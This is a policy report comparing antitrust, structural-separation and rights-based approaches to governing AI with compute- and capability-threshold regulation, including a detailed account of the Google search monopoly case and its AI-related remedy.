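# Antitrust and Rights-Based Remedies versus Capability-Threshold Regulation of AI

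## Two approaches to governing AI and the terms they use

Most people who want governments to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) are worried mainly about one of two harms. Some worry about private power. A few very large companies control the technology, and banks, employers and police forces already use automated systems to make decisions that the people affected cannot inspect or contest. People with this concern favour antitrust law, which protects competition between firms, and legal rights over data and automated decisions. Others worry that the most capable AI systems can help an attacker disable infrastructure or build a biological weapon, or can act in ways their developers cannot control. They favour rules that apply once a system crosses a threshold of size or dangerous ability. These rules require tests before release and, in the strictest versions, a government licence.

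Both groups argue mostly about *foundation models*, large AI models that are trained on broad data and that companies use to build many products. A *frontier model* is a foundation model at or near the highest capability of its time. Companies that make frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called *frontier labs*.

### Private power and present injury

In *Artificial Power* (2025), the AI Now Institute, a US research group, argues that whether ChatGPT is useful matters less than whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society. Around 2012 it became clear that models improved when developers used more data and computing power. The companies that already had both moved quickly to secure their lead, and later arrivals such as OpenAI and Anthropic depended on them for money and data centres. AI Now connects this history to the harm done by automated systems in hiring,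 banking and criminal justice, where the organisations that deploy them gain power and the people judged by them lose the means to object.

The Open Markets Institute, an antimonopoly research and advocacy group, recommends governing AI with the rules that governments once applied to railways, telephone networks and utilities. The main rules it recommends in *Envisioning and Governing AI in the Public Interest* are duties to serve all customers on equal terms and to let rival systems connect. *Structural separation*, a stronger measure from the same tradition, bars a firm in one layer of an industry from owning a business in another.

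In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, law professors Narechania and Sitaraman connect concerns about monopoly with concerns about harms such as biased hiring tools. They align their work with the law-and-political-economy movement, whose scholars study how law distributes wealth and power, whereas much competition scholarship looks only at efficiency. They argue that bias and poor privacy may partly result from market structure, because a concentrated industry produces fewer applications and so gives buyers less chance to choose a fairer one. This link is weaker than it looks, because the buyer of a hiring tool is the employer, and the rejected applicant has no choice to make. That is a good reason for this camp to want rights as well as competition, including the *algorithmic impact assessment*, a documented review of how an automated system may affect people's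 rights, made before or during its use.

### Dangerous capability

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, sets out the other approach. He proposes mandatory testing by a qualified third party for every model trained with more than a set amount of computation. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If they showed unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release, much as the US aviation regulator can ground an unsafe aircraft.

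Supporters of capability-threshold regulation argue that the state must act before a model's release because some harms cannot be remedied afterwards. A court can compensate a worker whom an algorithm wrongly fired, but it cannot undo an epidemic. The state therefore needs an easy way to identify the few models worth testing. A *compute threshold* does this by setting an amount of training computation above which legal duties begin, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Testing then shows whether the model has reached a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stricter safeguards or a halt. A developer's *safety framework* specifies in advance which safeguards each level requires.

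An article in Lawfare recounts an argument by Amanda Askell and colleagues that a race to the bottom on safety is a collective action problem. All the labs would do better by cooperating, yet each thinks defecting is in its own interest. A lab that believes it is more careful than its rivals also has a ready reason to keep racing.

Amodei's evidence is strongest on cybersecurity, where Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed that frontier models pose real risks. Amodei forecasts that risks from biological weapons may follow soon and that autonomous misbehaviour may not be far behind. The same essay makes part of AI Now's case look dated, because it describes models that write most of the code at the major AI companies, whereas AI Now wrote in 2025 of systems that fail at basic tasks. This does not affect AI Now's argument about power, which was meant to hold whether or not the technology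 works.

The labs' policy teams share this view with compute governance researchers, who study how to control AI through chips and training computation, and with staff at the government institutes that Britain and the United States founded to test models. AI Now distrusts those institutes. In a chapter on the industry's narratives, it points out that the institutes developed testing standards with companies such as Scale AI and Anthropic, and concludes that governments had agreed to regulate in lockstep with the industry.

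### The split of 2023

The two groups disagreed publicly in the spring of 2023. That March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that has since gathered more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused.

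The letter cited a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots", whose authors disowned the campaign. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) dismissed "powerful digital minds" as hype and listed harms already under way: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the rapid spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

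In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined more than 350 researchers, executives and others in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The ethics researchers feared that such warnings would crowd out their own. AI Now holds that this happened, and cites the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, where extreme risks dominated the agenda and Vice President Kamala Harris said in a speech on the sidelines that harms already occurring could "also feel existential". These episodes are suggestive, but they do not show how much attention present harms would have received otherwise.

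The two sides differed less in the remedies they proposed than in their rhetoric. The pause letter also called for audits, liability for harm and watermarking of synthetic media, and Gebru and colleagues endorsed watermarking. By October the Future of Life Institute had joined Encode Justice, a youth organisation, in a letter on licensing that addressed both present harms and emerging threats.

### Divided camps and a third group

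Views vary within both camps. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want Congress to create a single expert agency that would require safety testing, encourage competition and protect personal data. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor and antimonopoly writer, opposes a regulator for AI alone. In *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), Teachout argues that the companies' warnings of catastrophe justify stronger liability and more enforcement by states and private plaintiffs, and that a new federal licensing agency would be far easier for the companies to control. On the safety side, Amodei worries that AI companies could grow powerful enough to capture the state, as the East India Company did, and wants Congress to stop agencies from buying Americans' personal data in bulk for surveillance.

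The camps sometimes lobby on the same side. In June 2026 the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights objected to the Great American AI Act, a federal bill, because it left out civil rights. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, released a letter from more than 200 state lawmakers opposing the bill's override of state AI laws, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026).

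A third group opposes most new rules of either kind. In *The Global AI Conundrum for Antitrust Agencies*, Caffarra (2024) identifies start-ups, venture investors and technology lobbyists who want governments to leave a young technology alone. *Don't Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line*, from the International Center for Law and Economics, argues that AI markets show plenty of entry and rivalry, so aggressive antitrust action has little to correct.

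Opponents of new rules have borrowed the antitrust camp's charge of *regulatory capture*, which is that companies shape regulation to serve themselves. When AI companies asked for an exemption from antitrust law so that they could slow development together, the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360. Antimonopoly writers who make this charge usually want a different and tougher rule, while deregulators want none. The administration doesn't fit neatly into either group. In June 2026, as Ramzanali and Lenhart recount, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks.

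### The AI stack

Both diagnoses depend on how companies make and sell AI. The *AI stack* is the set of layers in the industry, from chips through cloud computing and data to models and applications. Narechania and Sitaraman trace ChatGPT through these layers as it stood when they wrote. The ChatGPT application used a model, GPT-4, which ran on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Azure used chips that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured. One layer further down, only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the smallest circuits, and each machine costs up to $200 million.

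The lower layers of the AI supply chain are less competitive. Narechania and Sitaraman put Nvidia's share of the market for AI graphics chips at between 80 and 95 percent, and identify Amazon, Microsoft and Google as the three dominant cloud providers. Competition is stronger among models, and stronger still among applications. But Caffarra stresses that competition among applications does not remove market power in the layers that supply them. A cloud provider with its own model can offer rival developers worse terms.

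Antimonopoly lawyers see the concentration of chip and cloud supply in a few firms as the problem, but people designing compute thresholds find it convenient, since a regulator can monitor a handful of suppliers far more easily than thousands of software firms.

Companies provide access to the model layer in two main ways. A company may keep its model on its own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), a channel through which other firms' software sends requests. This lets the company monitor use and cut off customers. Or it may release an *open-weight model*, publishing the weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) for anyone to download, run and modify. Developers who cannot afford to train a model can then build on this one, but people can also strip out its safeguards, and the company cannot recall the copies. Narechania and Sitaraman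 point out that whoever runs an open-weight model still depends on the lower layers, because they need chips and, usually, a cloud.

### Rules before harm, enforcement after it

Lawyers call a rule *ex ante* when it binds a company before any harm occurs, as a licence does, and enforcement *ex post* when it follows a harm or a breach, as a lawsuit does. Each camp proposes measures of both kinds. Antitrust and rights-based remedies include structural separation and impact assessments, which work in advance, and the pause letter's signatories wanted liability, which works afterwards.

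Narechania and Sitaraman would keep antitrust enforcement but rely more on rules set in advance. Antitrust cases proceed one at a time and take years, and US courts have narrowed the relevant doctrines over four decades. Teachout replies, in effect, that liability also discourages harm in advance, since investors will not fund a product that could bring ruinous damages, and that lawsuits helped make cars safer. This argument is persuasive for harms that a company could pay for, but much less so for a catastrophe whose damages would exceed the company's whole worth, because damages beyond that amount add no deterrence.

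Amodei concedes that advance rules may impose useless paperwork and miss the real danger if legislators write detailed requirements before a risk has taken shape. Anthropic therefore backed disclosure laws in 2025 and began supporting binding tests only when it judged that the risks had arrived.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

The Sherman Act of 1890 is the basis of US antitrust law. Section 1 forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. It requires an agreement between separate parties, so a lab that decides alone to slow its work does not breach it, but rivals who agree to slow down together might. Courts condemn some agreements outright, such as price-fixing, and weigh the effects of others. In September 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reported that four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an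 alleged agreement to slow down. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter labs from cooperating on safety, even on joint testing that is clearly beneficial.

Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids a firm to monopolise a market, to attempt it, or to conspire with others to do it. Size alone is not illegal, so the plaintiff must show that the firm holds monopoly power in a defined market and that it gained or kept that power by excluding rivals rather than by offering a better product. Slawson's *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* concentrates on foreclosure, in which a company that dominates chips, cloud computing or operating systems cuts AI rivals off from a necessary input or from their customers. Two later statutes extend antitrust law beyond Section 2. The Clayton Act covers mergers that may substantially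 lessen competition, and the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair methods of competition.

The table sets these laws beside the other tools, with the event that brings each one into play.

| Tool | Trigger | Target | Harm addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition enforcement | Suspect agreement, merger or exclusion of rivals | Firms in any layer of the stack | Loss of competition; concentrated power |
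| Structural separation | Ownership of businesses in two layers | Integrated firms, such as cloud providers with their own models | Favouring one's own products; shutting out rivals |
| Data rights | Collection or use of protected data | Firms that gather data or train models on it | Surveillance; unlawful taking of data |
| Algorithmic impact assessment | Planned or current use of a system that affects people's rights | Organisations that build or use the system | Discrimination; decisions people cannot contest |
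| Compute threshold | Training computation above a set number of FLOP | Frontier models and their developers | Dangerous capabilities, with size as a proxy |
| Pre-deployment evaluation | Approaching release of a model | The model's abilities and behaviour | Catastrophic misuse; loss of control |
| Safety framework | Test result at a capability threshold | The developer's safeguards | Catastrophic misuse; loss of control |
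| Licensing | Plan to train or release a covered model | The developer, which needs prior permission | Catastrophic harm that no one could reverse |

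## Competition cases and merger control against AI firms

In a monopolisation case under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the plaintiff must prove a relevant market, monopoly power and exclusionary conduct before the court considers a remedy. A merger case under the Clayton Act also usually starts with market definition, but the plaintiff must then predict how the combined firm would behave, often before the merger has taken place.

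Much depends on the first stage, defining the market, because a company can have a large share of a narrow market and a small share of a wide one. Courts define the market by asking which products buyers treat as interchangeable. The answer is unsettled for AI. ChatGPT, for example, might compete only with other chatbots, or with search engines too.

### Concentration from chips to chatbots

US agencies measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. Under the 2023 federal merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800, and the agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it leaves the index above that level and raises it by more than 100. A merger of firms with shares *a* and *b* raises the index by 2*ab*, so even firms with 10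 and 6 percent of the market would add 120.

Narechania and Sitaraman's range for Nvidia is still the best available figure for chips. Synergy Research Group, a market analyst, estimated shares of world spending on cloud infrastructure for the third quarter of 2025. The venture firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated what businesses spent on models in 2025. The Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* gives chatbot shares for January 2025, which are old for this market.

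| Layer | Largest shares (percent) | Index from those shares alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Nvidia 80–95 | 6,400–9,025 |
| Cloud infrastructure, late 2025 | Amazon 29, Microsoft 20, Google 13 | 1,410 |
| Models bought by businesses, 2025 | Anthropic 40, OpenAI 27, Google 21 | 2,770 |
| Chatbots, January 2025 | ChatGPT 59.5, Microsoft Copilot 14.3, Google Gemini 13.5 | 3,927 |

The figures in the chatbot row depend heavily on how the market is defined. ChatGPT and Copilot both ran on OpenAI's models, and counting them together, as the Mercatus Center does, gives a share of 73.8 percent and an index above 5,600. The cloud row probably understates concentration for AI developers, since it includes ordinary storage and web hosting. The index measures each layer separately, so it does not capture cloud companies' part-ownership of model developers, which is the arrangement that most worries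 antimonopoly writers.

### The search case against Google

The most complete test of antitrust law against a large AI company began as a case about search engines. The Justice Department and 11 states sued Google in October 2020, and a larger group of states led by Colorado brought a parallel suit. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, as Fortune (2025) reported. The US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) sets out the findings in detail. It is a party's brief, but it cites the judge's opinions page by page.

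Google argued that the market should include specialised sites such as Expedia. Judge Mehta excluded them because only a general search engine answers questions of every kind and sends users on to other websites. People who use specialised sites also use general search more, which suggests that the two services complement each other. Google had 89 percent of the resulting market, and nearly 95 percent on mobile devices. High entry costs, Google's dominant brand and its control of distribution kept newcomers out. In a second market, for text advertisements beside search results, the judge had direct evidence of market power because Google raised prices, often by 5 to 15 percent at a time, without considering what competitors charged.

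Under its exclusionary contracts, Google paid Apple, phone makers, wireless carriers and browser companies a share of its advertising revenue to be the default search engine. These payments reached $26.3 billion in 2021, almost four times all of Google's other search costs combined. About half of US queries were entered through the defaults these contracts secured, which users could change but few did.

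Judge Mehta found that the contracts did lasting damage because search engines improve by learning from their users. Each query and click helps an engine rank results, better results attract more users, and the extra revenue pays for the next default contract. Google trained one part of its ranking system on 13 months of user data, and Microsoft would have needed more than 17 years to collect as much. Neeva, a start-up founded by a former Google executive, built an index that could answer 60 percent of queries on its own. It closed within four years of launching its search engine, partly because it could not reach users efficiently. The payments to Apple, $20 billion in 2022, also gave Apple a reason not to build a search engine.

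The burden then shifted to Google to show that the contracts benefited competition, and the judge found that the record supported none of its justifications. Google argues on appeal that Apple and the browser maker Mozilla "sensibly chose" the engine that served their users best and earned them the most, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. That may well be true of any single contract, but the judge was concerned about their cumulative effect: distributors preferred Google at each renewal partly because earlier contracts had kept its rivals weak.

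### The remedy and its reach into AI

The Justice Department asked the court to make Google sell its Chrome browser and share data with rivals (Corrigan, 2025). In *AI Monopolies Are Coming. Now's the Time to Stop Them*, Jack Corrigan, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, supported both requests as a way to stop Google from extending its search monopoly into AI. The Department also wanted a ban on payments for default placement.

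In September 2025 Judge Mehta granted part of this request. He refused to order a sale of Chrome because a more drastic remedy needs stronger proof that the illegal conduct caused the monopoly, and Google's contracts had contributed significantly to its position but were not the only reason for it. He accepted that a payment ban could stimulate competition, but rejected it for fear that it would hurt the phone and browser companies that get part of their income from Google.

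The order as it stands has three main parts:

- **Contracts.** For six years Google may not make exclusive distribution deals for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or its Gemini AI app, according to MediaPost's *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Seeks To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate*. It may still pay to be the default if the distributor can change its choice every year.
- **Data.** Google must give qualifying rivals a one-time copy of certain data from its search index, as well as certain data about how users search and click. Rivals pay for this, and Google keeps data that is largely the product of its own engineering.
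- **Syndication.** For five years Google must supply rivals with search results and text advertisements on terms no worse than those it already offers commercially. In its first year a rival may use Google's results for at most 40 percent of its queries, and the cap then falls, so that the rival has to build an engine of its own.

Generative AI was hardly an issue at the 2023 trial, but it was central to the remedy hearings in 2025. Judge Mehta heard evidence that chatbots which draw on a search index serve much the same purpose as a search engine, and concluded that Google could use the same methods against them that it had used against Bing. Google objected that no one had proved an AI monopoly. But Google had proposed extending the contract limits to AI products, so it could not easily argue that AI was outside the case.

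The parties then disagreed about what counts as an AI product. The government's definition included anything that uses generative AI, which would have covered features of Gmail and Google Photos. Google's definition might have covered little beyond Gemini and Google Assistant. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) defines AI products as those whose principal functions include answering questions on a wide variety of topics from a broad range of public information.

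To get the data, an AI company must become a "Qualified Competitor" by meeting data-security standards, accepting regular audits, posing no risk to US national security, and showing a plan to invest and compete in or with the search or search-advertising markets. It must also requalify every year, a rule Google asked for. The judge agreed that a company might otherwise collect the data and drop its plans to compete. The national-security condition will probably keep out Chinese developers such as DeepSeek.

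Judge Mehta expected Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to requalify easily. Two of those three are among the most powerful companies in AI, which makes the result awkward for anyone whose main worry is concentrated private power. The order should make it easier to compete with Google in answering questions, but it doesn't give anyone access to chips, cloud capacity or Google's models.

### The appeals

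Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department and the states appealed in February. The government asked for a ban on payments for default placement but did not renew its request for a sale of Chrome. Without a ban, the states argue in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, Google stays "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". Judge Mehta had thought continued payments more tolerable than before because AI companies had more money to bid with than older search rivals did, but he offered to reconsider a ban if competition did not recover.

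The government argues that a court must first decide what would restore competition, and may consider side effects only when choosing between remedies that would work. Critics on the other side think the order already goes too far. The Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, told the appeals court in *United States v. Google LLC* (2026) that the order covers AI markets that no court had judged and forces Google to deal with rivals without evidence that this would cure a proven violation.

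The contract limits took effect on 3 February 2026, but the sharing provisions have moved slowly. A technical committee has to advise on security standards and help choose who qualifies. The US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs’ First Status Report on Google’s Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026) shows that the committee's first three members spent January to March negotiating their own terms of service, and that rivals could expect data in late autumn 2026 or early winter 2027 at the earliest. Once the plaintiffs settle the privacy safeguards for user data, Google has six months to put them in place.

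In May 2026 Judge Mehta refused to suspend the sharing provisions during the appeal because they were still months away and no one could yet point to any concrete harm from them, according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026). Google can ask again, and it has also told the judge that the enforcers' plans exceed the order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. The appeals court could still reverse the finding of monopoly, and Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that the two sides jointly asked it to hear argument as soon as 9 December 2026.

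### Partnerships that stop short of a merger

Merger control has had less scope to act, because the largest technology companies have mostly taken minority stakes in the leading AI developers, signed cloud contracts with them or hired away their founders instead of buying them. Microsoft recruited staff from the start-up Inflection, Amazon hired the co-founders of Adept, and Google hired those of Character.AI. The European Commission reviewed Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI and concluded that it was not a merger.

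In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. For the study, the FTC used its power to demand documents from companies without first accusing them of wrongdoing. The cloud companies had received equity and a share of revenue, and some had rights to be consulted, to exercise some control or to be an exclusive supplier. The developers had committed to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services, which returned that money to the investor as sales.

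Staff saw several ways this could harm competition. Other developers might struggle to get computing power and engineers, and the funded developer might find it costly to change cloud provider. The investor might also learn technical and business secrets that its competitors could not see. The study did not find that anyone had broken the law.

ChatGPT users sued Microsoft, alleging that it had undermined OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud. In 2026 a federal judge in California refused to send their claims to private arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. Because the dismissal came before trial, it provides little evidence about whether the exclusive arrangement did any harm.

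There is also a good argument that these deals increased competition. Perault, a technology policy researcher who discloses that his consulting clients include technology firms, points out that money from Google and Amazon helped make Anthropic a well-funded rival to OpenAI and meant that the leading models ran on several clouds, not only Microsoft's. A ban on such investments would have protected OpenAI, which already had its funding. This argument is persuasive about the past but less reassuring about a developer's later freedom to leave its investor's cloud, which the FTC's staff were asking about.

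### Is the AI market contestable?

Economists call a market contestable when newcomers can enter so easily that even a dominant firm has to behave as if it had rivals. Those who think AI is contestable point first to the record of entry. In September 2023, according to the Mercatus Center, OpenAI's GPT-4 had most of the market and a commanding technical lead. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had built models that outperformed it. Menlo Ventures estimated that OpenAI's share of business spending on models fell from half in 2023 to about a quarter in 2025.

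Perault adds that users can switch between chatbots easily. They leave behind only their prompt history, and many ask several models the same question and compare the answers. A social network is harder to leave, because a user's friends would have to leave too. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The Missing Rival* criticizes regulators for building their theories around American companies and ignoring Chinese competition. DeepSeek is the usual example, and later open-weight models such as Kimi K3 have strengthened the point.

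Corrigan argues that American developers had all pursued ever-larger models, and that a more varied industry might have produced DeepSeek's efficient methods in the United States. This is speculation, and it fits poorly with DeepSeek having entered the market at all.

The stronger reply concerns the layers around the model, where Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, identifies four chokepoints: computing resources, data, access to models, and distribution to users. A new developer with an excellent model may still rent its computers from a competitor and reach its customers through that competitor's phones, browsers and office software. Sixteen new laboratories give Nvidia more customers without weakening its position.

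The evidence on distribution is mixed. The search case showed that most people stayed with the default even when they could switch in a few taps, so the ability to switch is not enough to infer competition. Chatbots have also begun to remember earlier conversations, so users now have more to lose by leaving than when Perault wrote. But ChatGPT became the most popular chatbot without being the default on any major phone, while Google's chatbot came third even though Google owned both Android and Chrome. Defaults matter most when products are hard to tell apart, and in 2023 ChatGPT was clearly better. If the leading assistants become similar in quality, companies that control phones will have a greater advantage.

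The case that markets are contestable is therefore good for models, weak for chips, and unresolved for distribution. Training data is less of an obstacle than regulators feared, since developers can buy it or collect it from the public web. Fresh data about what people search for is harder to get, and Judge Mehta ordered Google to share this kind of data.

### Slow cases and fast models

The search case took almost four years to reach a finding of liability and more than five to reach a final judgment. Rivals will have waited at least six years for the first shared data. By comparison, 16 laboratories had models ahead of GPT-4 within 20 months of its release. Evidence collection for the trial closed in June 2022, five months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, so a court that had followed that evidence strictly would have designed a remedy for a market without chatbots.

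Judge Mehta avoided this by taking new evidence at the remedy stage, which shows that courts can adapt. But it also opened the order to the objection that it regulates markets that were not at issue in the trial. US agencies have also not won a quick structural remedy. They have now lost all three of their attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

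Slow cases can still be worth bringing where the market changes slowly. In 1956 an antitrust settlement forced the telephone monopoly AT&T to license its patents, more than 7,800 of them, without charge. Economists whom Corrigan cites found that follow-on innovation outside telecommunications rose by 15 percent. Control of chips and operating systems may last long enough for a similar remedy to matter, though a lead in models probably will not.

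European regulators have tried to act faster. The Digital Markets Act, an EU law that sets duties for the largest platforms in advance, already required Google to share search data. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, the Commission opened proceedings to specify how on 27 January 2026 and finished on 16 July, making AI chatbots with search functions eligible to receive the data. On the same day, it told Google to give rival AI services equal access to features of Android (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026). The proceedings took only six months, but they just filled in the details of a duty that had applied since 2024. An analysis in Tech Policy Press argues that Google had used its discretion under the European law to undermine similar remedies, and that the American arrangement,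 led by the plaintiffs and a technical committee, is preferable.

Authorities can also save time by imposing interim measures while an investigation continues. In July 2025 Italy's competition authority began investigating Meta for building its own AI assistant into WhatsApp. That October Meta announced new terms that would bar rival general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp's interface for businesses. The authority widened its case, and in December it ordered Meta to suspend the terms until the authority reached a decision. The European Commission opened its own investigation the same month, and in February 2026 it told Meta that it too intended to impose interim measures.

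The International Center for Law & Economics objects that Italy began its proceedings before establishing any harm to consumers. Investigations always begin before their findings, so the objection is stronger against the interim order, which bound Meta before a full decision. Regulators who act this early will sometimes stop harmless conduct. But if Italy had waited as long as the American courts did over search, rival assistants could have spent years without access to WhatsApp's users, and some might have closed, as Neeva did.

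## Structural separation and duties to deal fairly

Google must share its search data because a court found that it had broken the law. Narechania and Sitaraman prefer rules that would apply before any violation. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, they take these rules from the law of networks, platforms and utilities, which American governments developed for industries such as railways, telephones, banking and electricity.

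Sitaraman and Narechania, in *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, explain that the comparison fits because customers buy computing power to make something else, data centres need enormous capital, and large providers have lower unit costs than small ones. Competition can fail in such industries. American railway companies, for example, raced to build tracks, cut prices until many went bankrupt or merged, and abandoned lines. Legislators came to accept that there would be few suppliers, and regulated how those suppliers treated the customers who depended on them.

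### The tools and their precedents

Structural separation removes a supplier's reason to favour its own business. Under the Hepburn Act of 1906, US railways could not carry goods, except timber and timber products, from any company in which they had a stake. A railway that owned a coal mine might otherwise have moved its own coal first and charged rival mines more. The rule was easy to enforce because an inspector only had to find out what the railway owned.

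The Hepburn Act covered partial stakes as well as outright ownership. A rule for AI would need to do the same to reach the minority stakes that merger control has mostly missed. An AI Now Institute essay describes how Britain's competition authority closed its review of Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic. Anthropic's British turnover was below £70 million and the two companies did not reach a 25 percent share of any market, so the authority never had to decide how much influence Amazon had gained. A limit on shareholdings would apply regardless of turnover.

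Non-discrimination rules let a company keep both businesses but require it to treat outside customers as it treats its own divisions. Regulators traditionally made utilities publish their prices, forbade them to charge anything else, and sometimes set the prices themselves. Narechania and Sitaraman would also combine these rules with separation, because a cloud company with no model of its own could still turn customers away or overcharge some of them.

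Interoperability rules make it easier to leave a supplier. US regulators required telephone companies to connect calls to each other's networks and to let customers keep their numbers when they switched. Open-banking laws in many countries let other firms build services on top of banks' core functions. For AI, a common programming interface would let a developer train a model on one cloud and run it on another, or replace one company's model with a rival's. Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest requiring competitors to train shared models through federated learning, in which each participant keeps its own data. This would demand much more of companies than number portability does, because competitors would be building the product together.

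### A cloud company that owns a model developer

Suppose a cloud company owns a model developer and also rents computers to that developer's rivals. The computing for each unit of model output costs the cloud company $4, and it charges rivals $8 for it. Its own developer sells each unit for $10, and any developer must spend another $3 to produce and sell it. An equally efficient rival that matches the $10 price loses $1 per unit ($10 − $8 − $3), while the cloud company and its developer together earn $3 ($10 − $4 − $3).

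Lawyers call this a margin squeeze, and US antitrust law offers little protection against it. Internet providers complained that AT&T charged them high wholesale prices for its lines while selling its own retail service cheaply. The Supreme Court rejected their claim in 2009 because AT&T had no duty to sell to them at all. Hovenkamp, a law professor, writes that US courts have substantially narrowed the duty to deal with rivals more broadly.

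European law is stricter. In guidelines adopted in September, the European Commission (2026) treats a squeeze as probably abusive if it would make an equally efficient competitor lose money, even if that competitor could manage without the input. But this applies only if the supplier dominates the market for the input, which is hard to prove because no cloud company has even a third of the market. A rule that applied to every large cloud provider would avoid this problem.

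Price is only one way to favour an affiliate. When chips are scarce, the cloud company can supply its own developer first. Narechania and Sitaraman cite reports that Nvidia preferred not to give large allocations to companies trying to compete with it. A supplier can also copy a customer's product, as Amazon did in 2019 when it launched a database service based on the open-source MongoDB. Or it can restrict what customers build. Microsoft threatened to cut off search companies that used its licensed search data to train their own AI models.

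Separation would require the cloud company to sell its developer and keep no shares in it. The two could still do business, but the cloud company would no longer gain when a rival developer failed, because it would only lose a customer.

Google would lose the most from separation, since it designs chips, runs a cloud and builds the Gemini models. Chips designed for one repetitive task can run a trained model more cheaply than general-purpose chips, and they are easier to design alongside the model. Start-ups would also lose a source of funding, which is why Perault defended the investments in Anthropic. *AI Partnerships and Competition* (2025), a paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, adds that such deals give start-ups infrastructure and a way to reach customers.

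Narechania and Sitaraman say it is unclear whether integration or separation would serve customers better, at least for chips and cloud computing. They would leave those two layers together for now and separate the cloud from the models above it. They recall that in the early debate over broadband, some argued that an internet provider had to control the cables to give good service. Such claims are hard to check because a company can present a commercial motive as an engineering need. Narechania and Sitaraman would therefore give a regulator technical experts and the power to demand information. That is sensible, but it makes separation less simple, which is part of its appeal, because the regulator must understand the engineering before deciding where to divide the companies.

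### What a lighter duty would do

Under a non-discrimination duty, the cloud company could keep its developer and the gains from designing chips and models together, but it would have to offer everyone the same prices, the same priority for chips and the same notice of new features.

Equal prices alone would not stop the squeeze in the example. The cloud company could also charge its own developer $8. The developer would then report a loss of $1 on each sale, but the corporate group would still earn $3 because the $8 would stay within it. To protect rivals, the regulator would have to cap the price of computing or test whether the company's own developer could make a profit at the price outsiders pay. The European Commission uses this profit test in margin-squeeze cases.

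Narechania and Sitaraman consider non-discrimination second-best because it is harder to enforce. A regulator must audit the company's conduct or rely on complaints from customers, who may be afraid to report a supplier they depend on.

A duty to share can also weaken investment. *Data, Digital Markets and Refusal to Supply*, from the British communications regulator Ofcom, warns that forced access may help competition at first but leave companies with less reason to build new facilities. This risk is greatest when regulators set the access price too low, and smaller when a rule only requires equal treatment and lets the company charge enough to recover its costs.

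### AI Now's versions of separation

The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* lists several forms that separation could take, and they would affect different companies:

- Keeping cloud companies out of the market for foundation models would force Google to give up either Gemini or its cloud business.
- Making the largest technology companies sell their cloud businesses would leave Google with Gemini, which would then have to rent its computers.
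- Keeping foundation model companies out of other AI markets would also restrict OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell applications built on their own models.
- Barring chip designers from investing in AI developers would apply to Nvidia.

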